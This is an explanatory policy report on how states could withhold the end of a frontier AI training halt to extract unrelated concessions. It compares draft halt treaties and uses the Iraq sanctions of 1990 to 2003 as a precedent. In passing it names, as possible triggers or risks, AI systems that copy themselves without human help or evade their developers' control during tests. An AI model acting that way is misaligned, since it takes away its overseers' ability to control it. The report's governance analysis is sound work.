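# Withholding the end of an AI halt as leverage for unrelated demands

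## How the power to end a halt becomes bargaining power

A halt on frontier AI training is an agreement between states to stop training the most capable AI systems for a time. Proposals usually cap the amount of computation developers may use to train a system. A conditional halt begins when a danger sign the parties named in advance appears, such as a system that can copy itself to other computers without human help. It ends when other conditions the parties wrote down are met. Somebody has to decide that they have been met, and this is the resumption decision. It can lift the whole halt or only part of it, since the parties can raise the cap in steps.

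No international AI halt is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. But War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country and include no means of verification or enforcement. Evidence about how a halt might end therefore comes from draft agreements and other restrictions that states have had to lift or renew, such as sanctions, a food safety ban and export controls on technology. In some of those cases, a state that could keep the restriction in place asked for something largely unrelated to the restriction's purpose.

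One alarming test result may be enough to start a halt, but ending it requires a judgement that the danger has passed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that conditions that track the real risk closely, such as progress in safety research, tend to be hard to verify unambiguously, while those anyone can verify, such as a calendar date, track it poorly. This leaves room for discretion, and whoever holds it can ask for something in return for agreeing to end the halt.

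### Who might control the decision

The most obvious body to hold the power to end a halt is a council of states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, contains a full draft treaty with such a council. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so a proposed change would fail unless both agreed. Each would therefore be a blocking state, a state whose refusal is enough to keep a restriction in place.

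A technical body could decide instead. Under the same draft, a Coalition Technical Body can order a pause in a training run that shows worrying capabilities and keep the run paused until it considers it safe to proceed. Such a body acts as a certifier, reporting whether the conditions for lifting a restriction hold. But states stay involved, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. According to Finke, states would want to keep such a veto because experts and governments may weigh risks such as mass unemployment and a system escaping human control differently, and because governments may see a binding expert verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

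National legislatures could also hold some of this power. If a state carries out the halt through a domestic law, its developers cannot lawfully resume until the legislature amends that law. Legislators who took no part in the negotiations can then attach their own demands to the amendment. The legislature can delay only its own country, unless the agreement requires every party to approve the change before anyone resumes.

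A state that controls the supply of AI chips can prolong a halt for others without a vote. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, so withholding them can stop others from training even after the halt has formally ended. The United States already limits China's access. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department took steps on 16 November 2026 to restrict that access further, including access to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Scher and colleagues float a more direct form of physical control, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's chip clusters so that either government could permanently shut off the other's.

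These forms of control can overlap, and drafters can create new ones by accident. Finke considers a condition under which the halt ends only once a joint global AI project exists. If the condition also requires a particular state to join the project, that state can stay out and so gains considerable influence over whether the agreement remains in force. Even people who favour a halt have not settled which institution should oversee it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists the choice among existing international institutions as an open question.

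### Linkage and unrelated demands

Linkage, an old practice in diplomacy, means making a decision on one matter depend on concessions in another. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger got Japan to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then occupied. But they refused to put the same kind of pressure on Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea.

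Issue linkage is not always harmful, either. Poast (2013) describes it as discussing two or more issues at once to settle them jointly, and examines two claims: that linkage makes agreement more likely, and that it gives states a reason to stay committed. He judged that both claims lacked direct and systematic evidence, and set out to supply it. If the claims hold, linkage could help bring reluctant states into a halt. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage states to join.

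Unrelated demands are harder for a state to refuse when they are attached to ending a halt than when they are attached to joining it. A state that dislikes the terms for joining can stay out and keep its freedom to train. Once under the halt, it has given up that freedom and can't regain it by refusing the new terms, and its losses grow the longer the halt lasts.

China and the United States already discuss AI in the same talks as other subjects that someone might link to it. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that at the summit where they agreed on the AI incident channel, the two governments also extended a trade truce by two months, continued work on cutting tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods and discussed American concerns about the supply of rare earths. Wu reports no condition that tied the AI channel to any of these. Still, the same two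 governments would be dealing with all of these matters when the time came to end a halt.

A demand is a legitimate condition for ending a halt if it is among the written conditions for lifting the halt or is needed to remove the danger that justified it. Otherwise, the demand is unrelated. The agreement shows whether a demand is among the written conditions, but judging whether it is needed is harder. One way to start is to ask whether the certifier would report anything different about the danger if the other side met the demand. If not, the demand has no bearing on the danger. If so, one still has to ask whether the danger would persist if the demand were not met, because a measure can help without being necessary.

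Suppose a state will agree to resume training only if another state lowers its steel tariffs. Unless the parties wrote steel tariffs into the halt agreement, this demand is clearly unrelated to the halt, because lowering the tariffs would not make the systems that caused alarm any less dangerous.

A demand for better security for model weights is clearly related to a halt. Weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the system without its developer's controls. If the parties halted training because they feared misuse, they have good reason to want protection against theft before anyone trains a more capable system. Scher and colleagues include strong controls on misuse and proliferation among the conditions that might have to hold before restrictions end. A demand for such security would count as related even if the drafters had forgotten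 to include it in the agreement, though a state could still abuse it, for example by insisting on equipment that only its own companies sell.

Limits on military AI may or may not be related to a halt, depending on why it began. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Suppose a halt were in force and one of the two governments refused to end it until this understanding was turned into binding limits. If the halt began because the parties feared that AI would speed up a crisis between nuclear powers, such limits would be part of the remedy. If it began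 because a system had evaded its developers' control during a test, the limits would do little about that danger. Finke lists military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence among the risks that signatories might want an agreement to reduce, so the demand could be either related or unrelated to the halt.

Whether a demand counts as related to the halt depends largely on how precisely the parties described the danger at the start. Scher and colleagues mention that leaders may want to require progress on "geopolitical destabilization" before lifting restrictions. If a treaty stated the condition only in those words, it would allow almost any security demand, and a determined negotiator could probably fit a trade dispute under it as well.

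### Default rules and the reverse veto

A default rule determines whether a restriction continues or lapses if the parties cannot agree. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration and requires consensus for changes, so its halt continues through any deadlock. They chose this to protect the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. Under a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, deadlock would end the halt.

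States can still use a halt as leverage if it has a sunset clause. A state that wants something can refuse to renew the halt, just as it could refuse to lift one that continues by default, and the states that still fear the danger then have to make concessions. Finke warns that a fixed expiry date would give interested parties a date around which to organise their efforts to influence the renewal decision, and that developers who expected the halt to lapse could spend it preparing to scale up.

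One agreement can contain both rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the computation limits immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A single member could therefore make an emergency tightening lapse by objecting to it, and could keep the main ban in place by objecting to lifting it.

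When a restriction continues until a new decision ends it, a veto can keep it in force. In the United Nations Security Council, each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision, which ordinarily stops the Council from acting. But once the Council has adopted a measure without an end date, ending it takes a new decision, which any permanent member can veto. In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto, a problem that the sanctions on Iraq had made pressing. He proposed that the Council write a different voting rule for ending a measure into the original resolution.

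The reverse veto changes who loses when members disagree. An ordinary veto keeps things as they were before anyone proposed to act, whereas a reverse veto lets one member, against the wishes of all the others, hold states to a measure that they may have supported only because they expected it to be temporary. A halt governed by consensus would give each member the same power. In a council of two, the member that refused would not even face pressure from a majority.

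### An invented example

In this invented example, units stand for whatever the two governments care about. The certifier has reported that the conditions for ending a halt are met, but the halt continues until both states agree to end it. Each month of delay, the blocking state loses 2 units and the blocked state loses 10, because the blocked state has more to gain from new systems. The blocking state asks for a trade concession from which it would gain 30 units and the blocked state would lose 40.

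The blocked state loses 10 units for every month that the halt continues, and it would lose 40 by conceding. It therefore does better to concede at once if it expects refusal to mean more than four months of delay. The blocking state loses 2 units for every month it waits, and the concession is worth 30 units to it, so it can wait 15 months before its losses exceed the value of the concession.

| Months before the blocked state concedes | Net gain of the blocking state | Total loss of the blocked state |
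|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 140 |
| 15 | 0 | 190 |

The blocked state's best choice depends on how long it expects the other side to hold out. If it expects three months, it would lose 30 units by waiting and should refuse the demand, but if it expects the full 15 months, it would lose 150 and should concede. The blocking state therefore has a motive to appear patient, for instance by announcing its demand publicly so that retreat would be embarrassing. It may also hold out for longer than 15 months, even if that limit made sense at the outset. By then it can't recover the units it has lost, and if it expects the concession next month, it would still rather lose 2 more units to gain 30.

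If one state is going to concede, both states do best when it concedes immediately, so a credible threat may cause no delay. An outside observer would see a halt that ended on time and a trade agreement signed the same week, which makes successful linkage hard to find in the historical record.

The example also shows that a halt can produce a bargain the states would not otherwise make. The state that wants the concession would gain 30 units from it, and the state that grants it would lose 40, so in ordinary trade talks no payment could satisfy both. The blocked state agrees because the other state can prolong the halt, and together they end up 10 units worse off than if they had resumed without the concession.

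A right to leave the agreement could limit how much the blocked state would concede. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If the blocked state could use that right, and leaving caused no other losses, it would lose 40 units during the notice period and have no reason to concede more than that. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no such limit. It requires twelve months' notice, and a departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so it could not resume training afterwards. Strict exit terms like these protect the halt against defectors, but they also give a blocking state more leverage.

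The calculation changes if the blocking state benefits from the halt itself. Suppose that it gains 3 units each month instead of losing 2, because it is behind in AI and the halt gives it time to catch up. The limit of 15 months no longer applies, since the state now gains by waiting. If it expects to be able to keep the halt going for two years, it stands to gain 72 units, and would therefore turn down a concession worth 30. The blocked state would lose 240 over the same two years, so there is still room for a deal with a much larger concession. But the blocking state might also demand something it expects the other side to reject, because it wants the halt to continue, and outside observers would be unable to distinguish this from hard bargaining.

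A halt could plausibly favour the state that is behind. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would cede the US technological lead, and Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But if the parties ban new training and leave existing models in use, the leader keeps the best models for as long as the ban lasts and may be in no hurry to end it.

### Two separate dangers

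So far the example has assumed that resumption is safe. The danger then is that a state blocks resumption to extract an unrelated concession. The blocked state either goes without the benefits of new systems or makes a concession for something it should have had without one. It may also become less willing to comply. Finke argues that signatories become more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs, and a government that had met every written condition and still could not resume would have a grievance. Other governments would presumably remember the episode when someone proposed the next halt.

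The other danger is that a blocked state offers concessions for an unsafe resumption, before the conditions are met and when the blocking state has good reason to refuse. A blocked state losing 10 units a month would give up to 120 to resume a year early. If the blocking state values its caution at less than that, it could consent in return for tariff cuts or chip licences. The new systems would put everyone at risk, including countries that had no vote and received nothing. Finke expects companies with a financial stake in AI development to put substantial effort into satisfying the conditions for relaxation, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve. Lobbying their governments to bargain for the missing consent could be cheaper for them than solving the safety problem.

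Taking away a state's power to block resumption would stop it from demanding concessions in return for a safe resumption, but it would also remove a safeguard against an unsafe one. An agreement could use the certifier's report to address these dangers separately. If the parties cannot resume without a favourable report, no state can use its vote alone to trade an unsafe resumption for concessions. If a favourable report ends the halt without a further vote, no state can hold up a safe resumption. An agreement could adopt both rules, but the pressure would then shift to the certifier. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body for a four-year term and adopts that body's budget, both by consensus, so either member could block a second term or hold up the budget.

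## What published AI halt proposals say about ending a halt

People who draft AI halt proposals have written far more about imposing a halt than about ending one. Finke notes that ending a halt has received little attention, and that some see the lack of consensus about it as a barrier to any agreement. The published texts range from instructions for a student competition to a fifteen-article treaty, and some have no voting rule.

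### Proposals without a voting rule

In April 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, announced a contest to draft a moratorium on large-scale AI research (*Student competition for drafting a treaty*, 2023). The moratorium had to last until it was "universally agreed that it is safe and ethical" to resume. The organisers did not specify who had to agree. If they meant every party, any state that joined could prolong the halt by withholding its agreement. A state with no AI industry could do so indefinitely, because it would lose almost nothing from the delay.

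Later that year Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed leaving the decision to an international agency. States would ban AI systems whose development took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps by a computer. The agency could lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy AI at and above the human level. But the draft has no rule for how the agency would decide this, and it does not create the agency. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one, but the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it. A state could therefore prolong the halt by stalling the negotiations, because there would be no agency to lift it. The parties would also review the limit every year, again without a voting rule, and Miotti expected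 them to lower it as training methods improved.

A party to this treaty could withdraw on six months' notice without giving up its chips. That would only slightly limit what a blocking state could extract. In the invented example, a blocked state that loses 10 units a month would lose 60 before it could leave, so it would still lose less by making the concession, which would lose it 40.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every UN member to sign a treaty that sets up an agency to approve large training runs. Under the treaty, nobody could train a general system more powerful than OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 unless it was guaranteed to be safe. PauseAI accepts that such a guarantee may prove impossible, in which case the halt would be permanent. Its proposal has no rules for voting in the agency or leaving the treaty.

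Finke points out that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all consent. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, a party usually cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A treaty that followed PauseAI's outline and added nothing would therefore give every UN member a veto over ending it, although the agency could still approve individual training runs.

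### Drafts with a governing council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XV gives the treaty essentially the same unlimited duration and strict exit terms as the draft by Scher and colleagues. Article IV bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to report runs above 10²² FLOP to an agency called the ISIA before training begins. A state that discovers a run over either threshold must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval.

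The same article protects states against some kinds of delay. If the ISIA does not respond to a reported run within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but the state can appeal excessive delays to the agency's director or the treaty's Executive Council. The agency can also permit exceptions above the upper limit, for activities such as medical technology, if two-thirds of the Executive Council agree, so no state could block an exception alone on a council of three or more members.

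The draft by Scher and colleagues uses much of the same wording but gives individual states more power to obstruct. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Either side may withhold approval or require changes, and the article sets no deadline and does not require either side to give reasons. Exceptions above the limit need no two-thirds vote, but either council member can veto them. A state could therefore use approval of individual training runs as leverage long before anyone proposed ending the halt.

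MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the two-country design by citing the large lead the United States and China have in AI. Scher and colleagues also want to require consent from only a few states, so that the agreement stays easy to change. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on lifting the halt, so they could neither withhold its end as leverage nor overrule a council member that did. If the council admitted more states, as the draft allows, each would gain a veto.

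A blocked state could use the draft's dispute procedure to complain that another state was abusing its veto. If the two could not settle the matter, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A council member could therefore prevent a finding against itself.

The draft does guard against ulterior motives in its rules on sabotaging or attacking AI facilities. Parties may do this only as a last resort, to stop someone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of destroying humanity. They may not use it as a pretext for regime change, seizing resources or wider military aims. A state that takes such action must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. The articles on revising the agreement and on its duration do not similarly limit why a council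 member may refuse to end the halt.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's announcement of their 2025 paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describes an international network of AI safety institutes that would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If the institutes also decided when a pause ended, a state seeking leverage would have to influence them, because it would have no veto.

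### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties signed between 1922 and 2017. None contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved. Most of the relevant clauses deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

Some of these treaties had a fixed term. The 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, was to run for fifteen years and could be extended by five. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term. The parties extended it by five years shortly before it was due to expire, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had a minimum term, after which any signatory could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan eventually did so. Under that rule, a state seeking leverage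 would have threatened to end the treaty.

START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed a party to withdraw only because of extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The drafts from Miotti, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues have the same requirement. So a state that leaves the halt has to give a reason connected with AI, but a council member that keeps other states in the halt does not. The requirement may not restrain states much in practice. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 under a similar clause, it cited American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

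### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke calls a condition for raising the compute limit a relaxation condition, and judges such conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even when somebody tries to manipulate it. It is verifiable if everyone can see, from evidence they trust, whether it holds. It preserves sovereignty if a state keeps a plausible way out when its view of AI changes. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

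He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from developing it. Governments that strongly fear a technology will accept more intrusion, and those that expect large gains have more to lose from a condition that prolongs a halt for no reason.

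| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
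| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a state would have had good reason to refuse to end a halt based on the first result.

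None of the four criteria directly measures how easily one state could block the end of a halt. Sovereignty comes closest, but it concerns a state's freedom to leave, and a state with that freedom can still have the power to keep the halt in force for the others.

### A five-year halt with conditions to follow

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it and later determine whether those conditions are met. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects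 on society.

If the parties have not agreed on the conditions after five years, they may extend the halt by two years or terminate it. Finke does not say what happens if they agree on neither, but the halt would presumably lapse, since he intends it to end after five years. As with any sunset clause, a state could then demand something in return for agreeing to the conditions or the extension. More than thirty governments could try this, since Finke assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO. He also offers a variation in which only some signatories need to agree.

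Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions for ending the halt, in case the organisation makes them too strict or too lax. But this would also let a state withhold its approval until it got what it wanted. Once the parties had accepted the conditions, a state would have less leverage, because the organisation would judge whether they had been met.

The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the signatories could still leave in time to stay ahead. The period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. But Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI. A state blocked from ending the halt would then lose the option of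 withdrawing from it.

### Actors who want a halt to continue

Finke wants conditions for relaxing a halt that stay accurate even if some actors put resources into prolonging it after safe development has become possible. His clearest example is a rule that relaxes the limits if no AI incidents occur. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A database he cites lists 370 AI incidents for 2025, with malicious actors behind 211 of them, so a saboteur could easily add a few without being noticed.

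Better evidence would help against sabotage, but a state with a vote can accept that development is safe and still refuse to resume it.

A condition can also give a state an unintended veto. Finke suggests that each signatory might have to submit a report on its plans for advanced AI before the limits relax. Any signatory could then delay resumption by not filing one. States have missed similar deadlines before. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted climate plans that were due in February, a figure Finke cites without connecting it to this risk. Most of the others were probably just late, but in an AI halt it would be hard to tell whether a state was late or was withholding its report as leverage.

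The global AI project that Scher and colleagues list as a possible condition has the same weakness if a particular state has to join. The certifier could not solve this, because if China stayed out to get lower tariffs, the certifier would have to report truthfully that a written condition had not been met. Finke also doubts that states would readily create such a project, since it could become powerful relative to any one of them.

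### Applying the test for unrelated demands

The table shows how each proposal deals with a state that refuses to end a halt until its other demands are met, and which of the proposal's terms a state could interpret broadly enough to present a wider demand as a written condition.

| Proposal | Could one state hold out? | Terms open to wider demands |
|---|---|---|
| *Student competition for drafting a treaty* | Yes, if every party must agree | "Ethical" to resume |
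| Miotti | No voting rule, but a state could stall the creation of the agency | "Necessary" governance measures, in the preamble |
| PauseAI | No voting rule, so every party could, unless the treaty adds one | "Strong democratic control" |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Not over exceptions, on a council of three or more | What the agency considers safe |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, the United States or China | Unemployment, concentration of power |
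| Finke | Yes, over the conditions or an extension | "Catastrophic societal developments" |

A demand for lower steel tariffs would fail the test under nearly all of these texts, though a government might call the tariffs unethical. The condition in Miotti's draft is the narrowest, because the agency needs evidence only that it can build advanced AI safely. But the draft also commits the parties to work towards sharing the benefits of AI around the world. A poorer state that refused to support resumption until it received a share would be relying on a treaty obligation, but its demand would still be unrelated, because benefit-sharing is not a condition for lifting the limit and would not make the systems safer.

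PauseAI's condition causes the opposite problem. The group wants democratic control because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country, which suggests it means shared control of the technology. But a government could read "democratic control" as a demand that its rival hold free elections. That demand would then arguably pass the test because it would be a written condition, although few people would consider it a safety measure.

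Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt in their explanation of the draft agreement, but the articles on revision and duration contain none. If states signed those articles unchanged, a state blocked from ending the halt would have no agreed list to cite and would have to argue about what the danger required. The researchers also say their agreement would allow a long halt even if leaders later came to believe a shorter one was acceptable. They consider this prudent because superintelligence may be hard to make safe, but it also means a council member could prolong the halt after nearly everyone else had concluded it should end.

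Under Finke's plan, the parties would not know which demands were related until they had agreed on the conditions for ending the halt. A state with enough leverage in year five could get its demand included in those conditions, for instance by presenting access to foreign markets as protection against mass unemployment. The demand would then count as related, and the organisation would have to check whether the other states had met it.

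## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: sanctions tied to the removal of a government

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and four days later the United Nations Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February. That had been the embargo's first purpose, but the Council kept most of the embargo in force to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council put a specific condition for ending the sanctions in writing, which few of the AI halt proposals do for ending a halt. But within six weeks the American and British governments had announced that sanctions would stay until Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, lost power, although no resolution required this.

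### Two routes to relief

The condition is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991. The resolution divided the embargo into two parts. Paragraph 21 dealt with the ban on selling goods to Iraq, and paragraph 22 with the ban on buying goods from Iraq, above all oil. Food could enter as soon as the seller notified the sanctions committee, and the committee could let in other essential civilian goods if no member objected.

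| | Iraq's imports (paragraph 21) | Iraq's exports (paragraph 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The "policies and practices" of Iraq's government, including how it carried out all relevant resolutions | Completion of the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13, and Council approval of a plan to compensate victims of the invasion |
| Timing | A review every sixty days | No date |
| Result | The Council decides whether to reduce or lift the ban | The ban has "no further force or effect" |

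The test for exports was fairly specific. Iraq had to declare its weapons within fifteen days, admit inspectors, give up the weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and accept long-term monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect everything else. The test for imports depended on the Iraqi government's policies and practices, which include nearly everything a government does, and the Council did not specify which of them had to change.

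Both bans could end only with the Council's agreement. Under paragraph 21, the Council reviewed the import ban and then decided whether to change it. Under paragraph 22, the export ban would lapse without a repealing resolution, but only "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had finished disarming. UNSCOM and the IAEA could report that the work was done, but they could not end either ban. Each permanent member therefore had a reverse veto, meaning it could keep either ban in place alone. If a favourable report had been enough to end the export ban, no single member could have done this for that ban.

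Even the test for lifting the export ban was unclear in places. Iraq had to promise never to acquire such weapons again, and it is hard to say when a state has completed a promise about the future. Paragraph 28 required the Council to consider "general progress towards the control of armaments in the region" when it reviewed the ban, which depended partly on Iraq's neighbours. The preamble also mentioned a need to be assured of Iraq's "peaceful intentions", which American officials later treated as a condition.

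Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, helped negotiate the text. In ADST's *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), an oral history, he recalls that the negotiators agreed on "a condition certain" for removing the sanctions but set no date. Moscow and Beijing insisted that the Council be ready to lift them if Saddam complied fully. According to Pickering, the American negotiators accepted this with Washington's full knowledge because they could not have got the resolution otherwise, and Washington later changed its mind.

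### A demand that no resolution contained

The first clear statements came in May 1991. Haass (1991), an adviser to President George H. W. Bush, promised in the speech *Iraq Cannot Have Peace With Saddam Hussein in Power* that "all possible sanctions will remain in place until he is gone". The next day the British prime minister, John Major, told a party conference that Britain would veto any attempt to weaken the sanctions "for so long as Saddam Hussein remains in power". Pienaar and Doyle (1991), covering the speech for *The Independent*, found little surprise at the UN, where people had long felt that the allies were changing their demands.

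Bush was less consistent. At *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany* (1991), he first promised to abide by the UN resolutions and said that the United States would lift sanctions only if Iraq complied with every provision. When a reporter asked whether sanctions could be lifted with Saddam still in power, Bush replied that his view "at this juncture" was that they should remain as long as Saddam did. Two days later his secretary of state, James Baker, took the same position before Congress. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991), in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, judged that Baker's testimony went beyond the terms of the ceasefire resolution.

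Pickering had promised other delegations that compliance would bring relief, but the State Department instructed him to say something different, so he put the two views into separate parts of one speech. Madeleine Albright, later secretary of state, told him that she was still confused after rereading it, and he replied that she should have been.

Saddam's removal was not a written condition, so whether the demand was unrelated depends on whether his removal was needed to end the danger. Haass thought that peace was unlikely while Saddam ruled, and Saddam had by then started two wars and used poison gas. A coup would not in itself have changed the number of missiles Iraq had, but it might have changed how Iraq meant to use them. That has some bearing on Iraq's "policies and practices", which paragraph 21 made relevant to the import ban. Under paragraph 22, the export ban depended only on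 whether Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. The demand was therefore unrelated as a reason to keep the export ban, but the vaguer wording of paragraph 21 left room for argument about the import ban.

The demand also made a bargain almost impossible. Saddam was very unlikely to accept his own removal in exchange for trade, and the people who suffered most from the embargo had no safe way to remove him. The American and British threat could prolong the sanctions, but Saddam was unlikely to leave power unless somebody overthrew him.

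The Clinton administration softened the position two months after taking office. In *Firm Pressure Is Still Needed Against Saddam Hussein*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Fisher (1993) reported that on 29 March 1993 the State Department had dropped the demand for Saddam's removal. Fisher thought the change weakened the pressure on Iraq. According to a Reuter report in The Independent, officials described it as an attempt to "depersonalise" the conflict and wanted to ask Iraq's government for better conduct instead.

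It is doubtful that much had changed. That same month, France, Russia and China proposed that the Council acknowledge Iraq's cooperation so far, and the United States and Britain refused. In a January 1994 speech quoted by the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, the official in charge of northern Gulf affairs denied that the policy had softened. He said Washington wanted full compliance with every resolution, from Saddam and from any government that replaced him. This included Resolution 688, which called on Iraq to stop repressing its people. Sarah Graham-Brown reported in 1995 for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, that American officials did not think Saddam's government could survive if it obeyed. Demanding compliance with every resolution was therefore close to demanding his removal, and had the advantage of resting on a UN text.

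In *Policy Speech on Iraq* (March 1997), Albright explicitly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every resolution, and that the evidence was "overwhelming" that Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. A change of government could change American policy, but a successor would also have to satisfy Washington about human rights, terrorism and its independence from countries such as Iran.

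Iraq's ambassador replied the next day in a *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* to the Council's president. He quoted paragraph 22 and argued that Albright had contradicted it. He was right about what the paragraph said on the export ban, though it also let Washington withhold its agreement. He complained, too, that the sanctions committee had approved only 62 of 359 contracts for food and medicine, and that the United States was holding up another 20. Iraq had good reason to present this in the worst light, but the complaint shows that a state could also use its position to delay individual shipments.

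That November, Iraq expelled the American members of the inspection team. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico*, responded that Saddam had ensured sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Many people took this as a return to the 1991 demand. It could also have been a prediction, since Clinton added that he could not agree to ease the main economic sanctions while Saddam was out of compliance. Two days earlier, in his *Statement on the United Nations Security Council Resolution on Iraq* (1997), he had described compliance as Iraq's way out.

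When reporters pressed the White House on the point that afternoon, McCurry (1997, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*) answered that Saddam's removal had "never been listed as a condition" by the Council and that the administration was not trying to reinterpret the resolutions. He also called the conditions for lifting sanctions a "moot point" in Saddam's case. It may have made little difference to the Iraqi government whether the Americans had added a condition or had merely decided that Iraq would never meet the existing ones.

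### Disputes among the permanent members

Graham-Brown reported in MERIP that the five permanent members were openly divided by 1995. Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22. The United States and Britain opposed lifting the sanctions in stages and wanted Iraq to comply with all relevant resolutions first, which in effect applied the wide test for imports to exports as well. France replied that Iraq had to obey only the resolutions the Council had adopted under its powers to deal with threats to peace, which in the French view did not include Resolution 688.

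The inspectors' reports could not settle the argument over easing the sanctions. From September 1994 Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, reported that the monitoring system was in place and being tested, but he doubted that Iraq had fully accounted for its past biological and chemical weapons work. Governments that wanted to ease the sanctions cited the progress on monitoring, while those opposed cited his doubts. If a certifier's report covers several conditions, parties will likely cite whichever finding supports their position unless they have agreed in advance which one ends the restriction.

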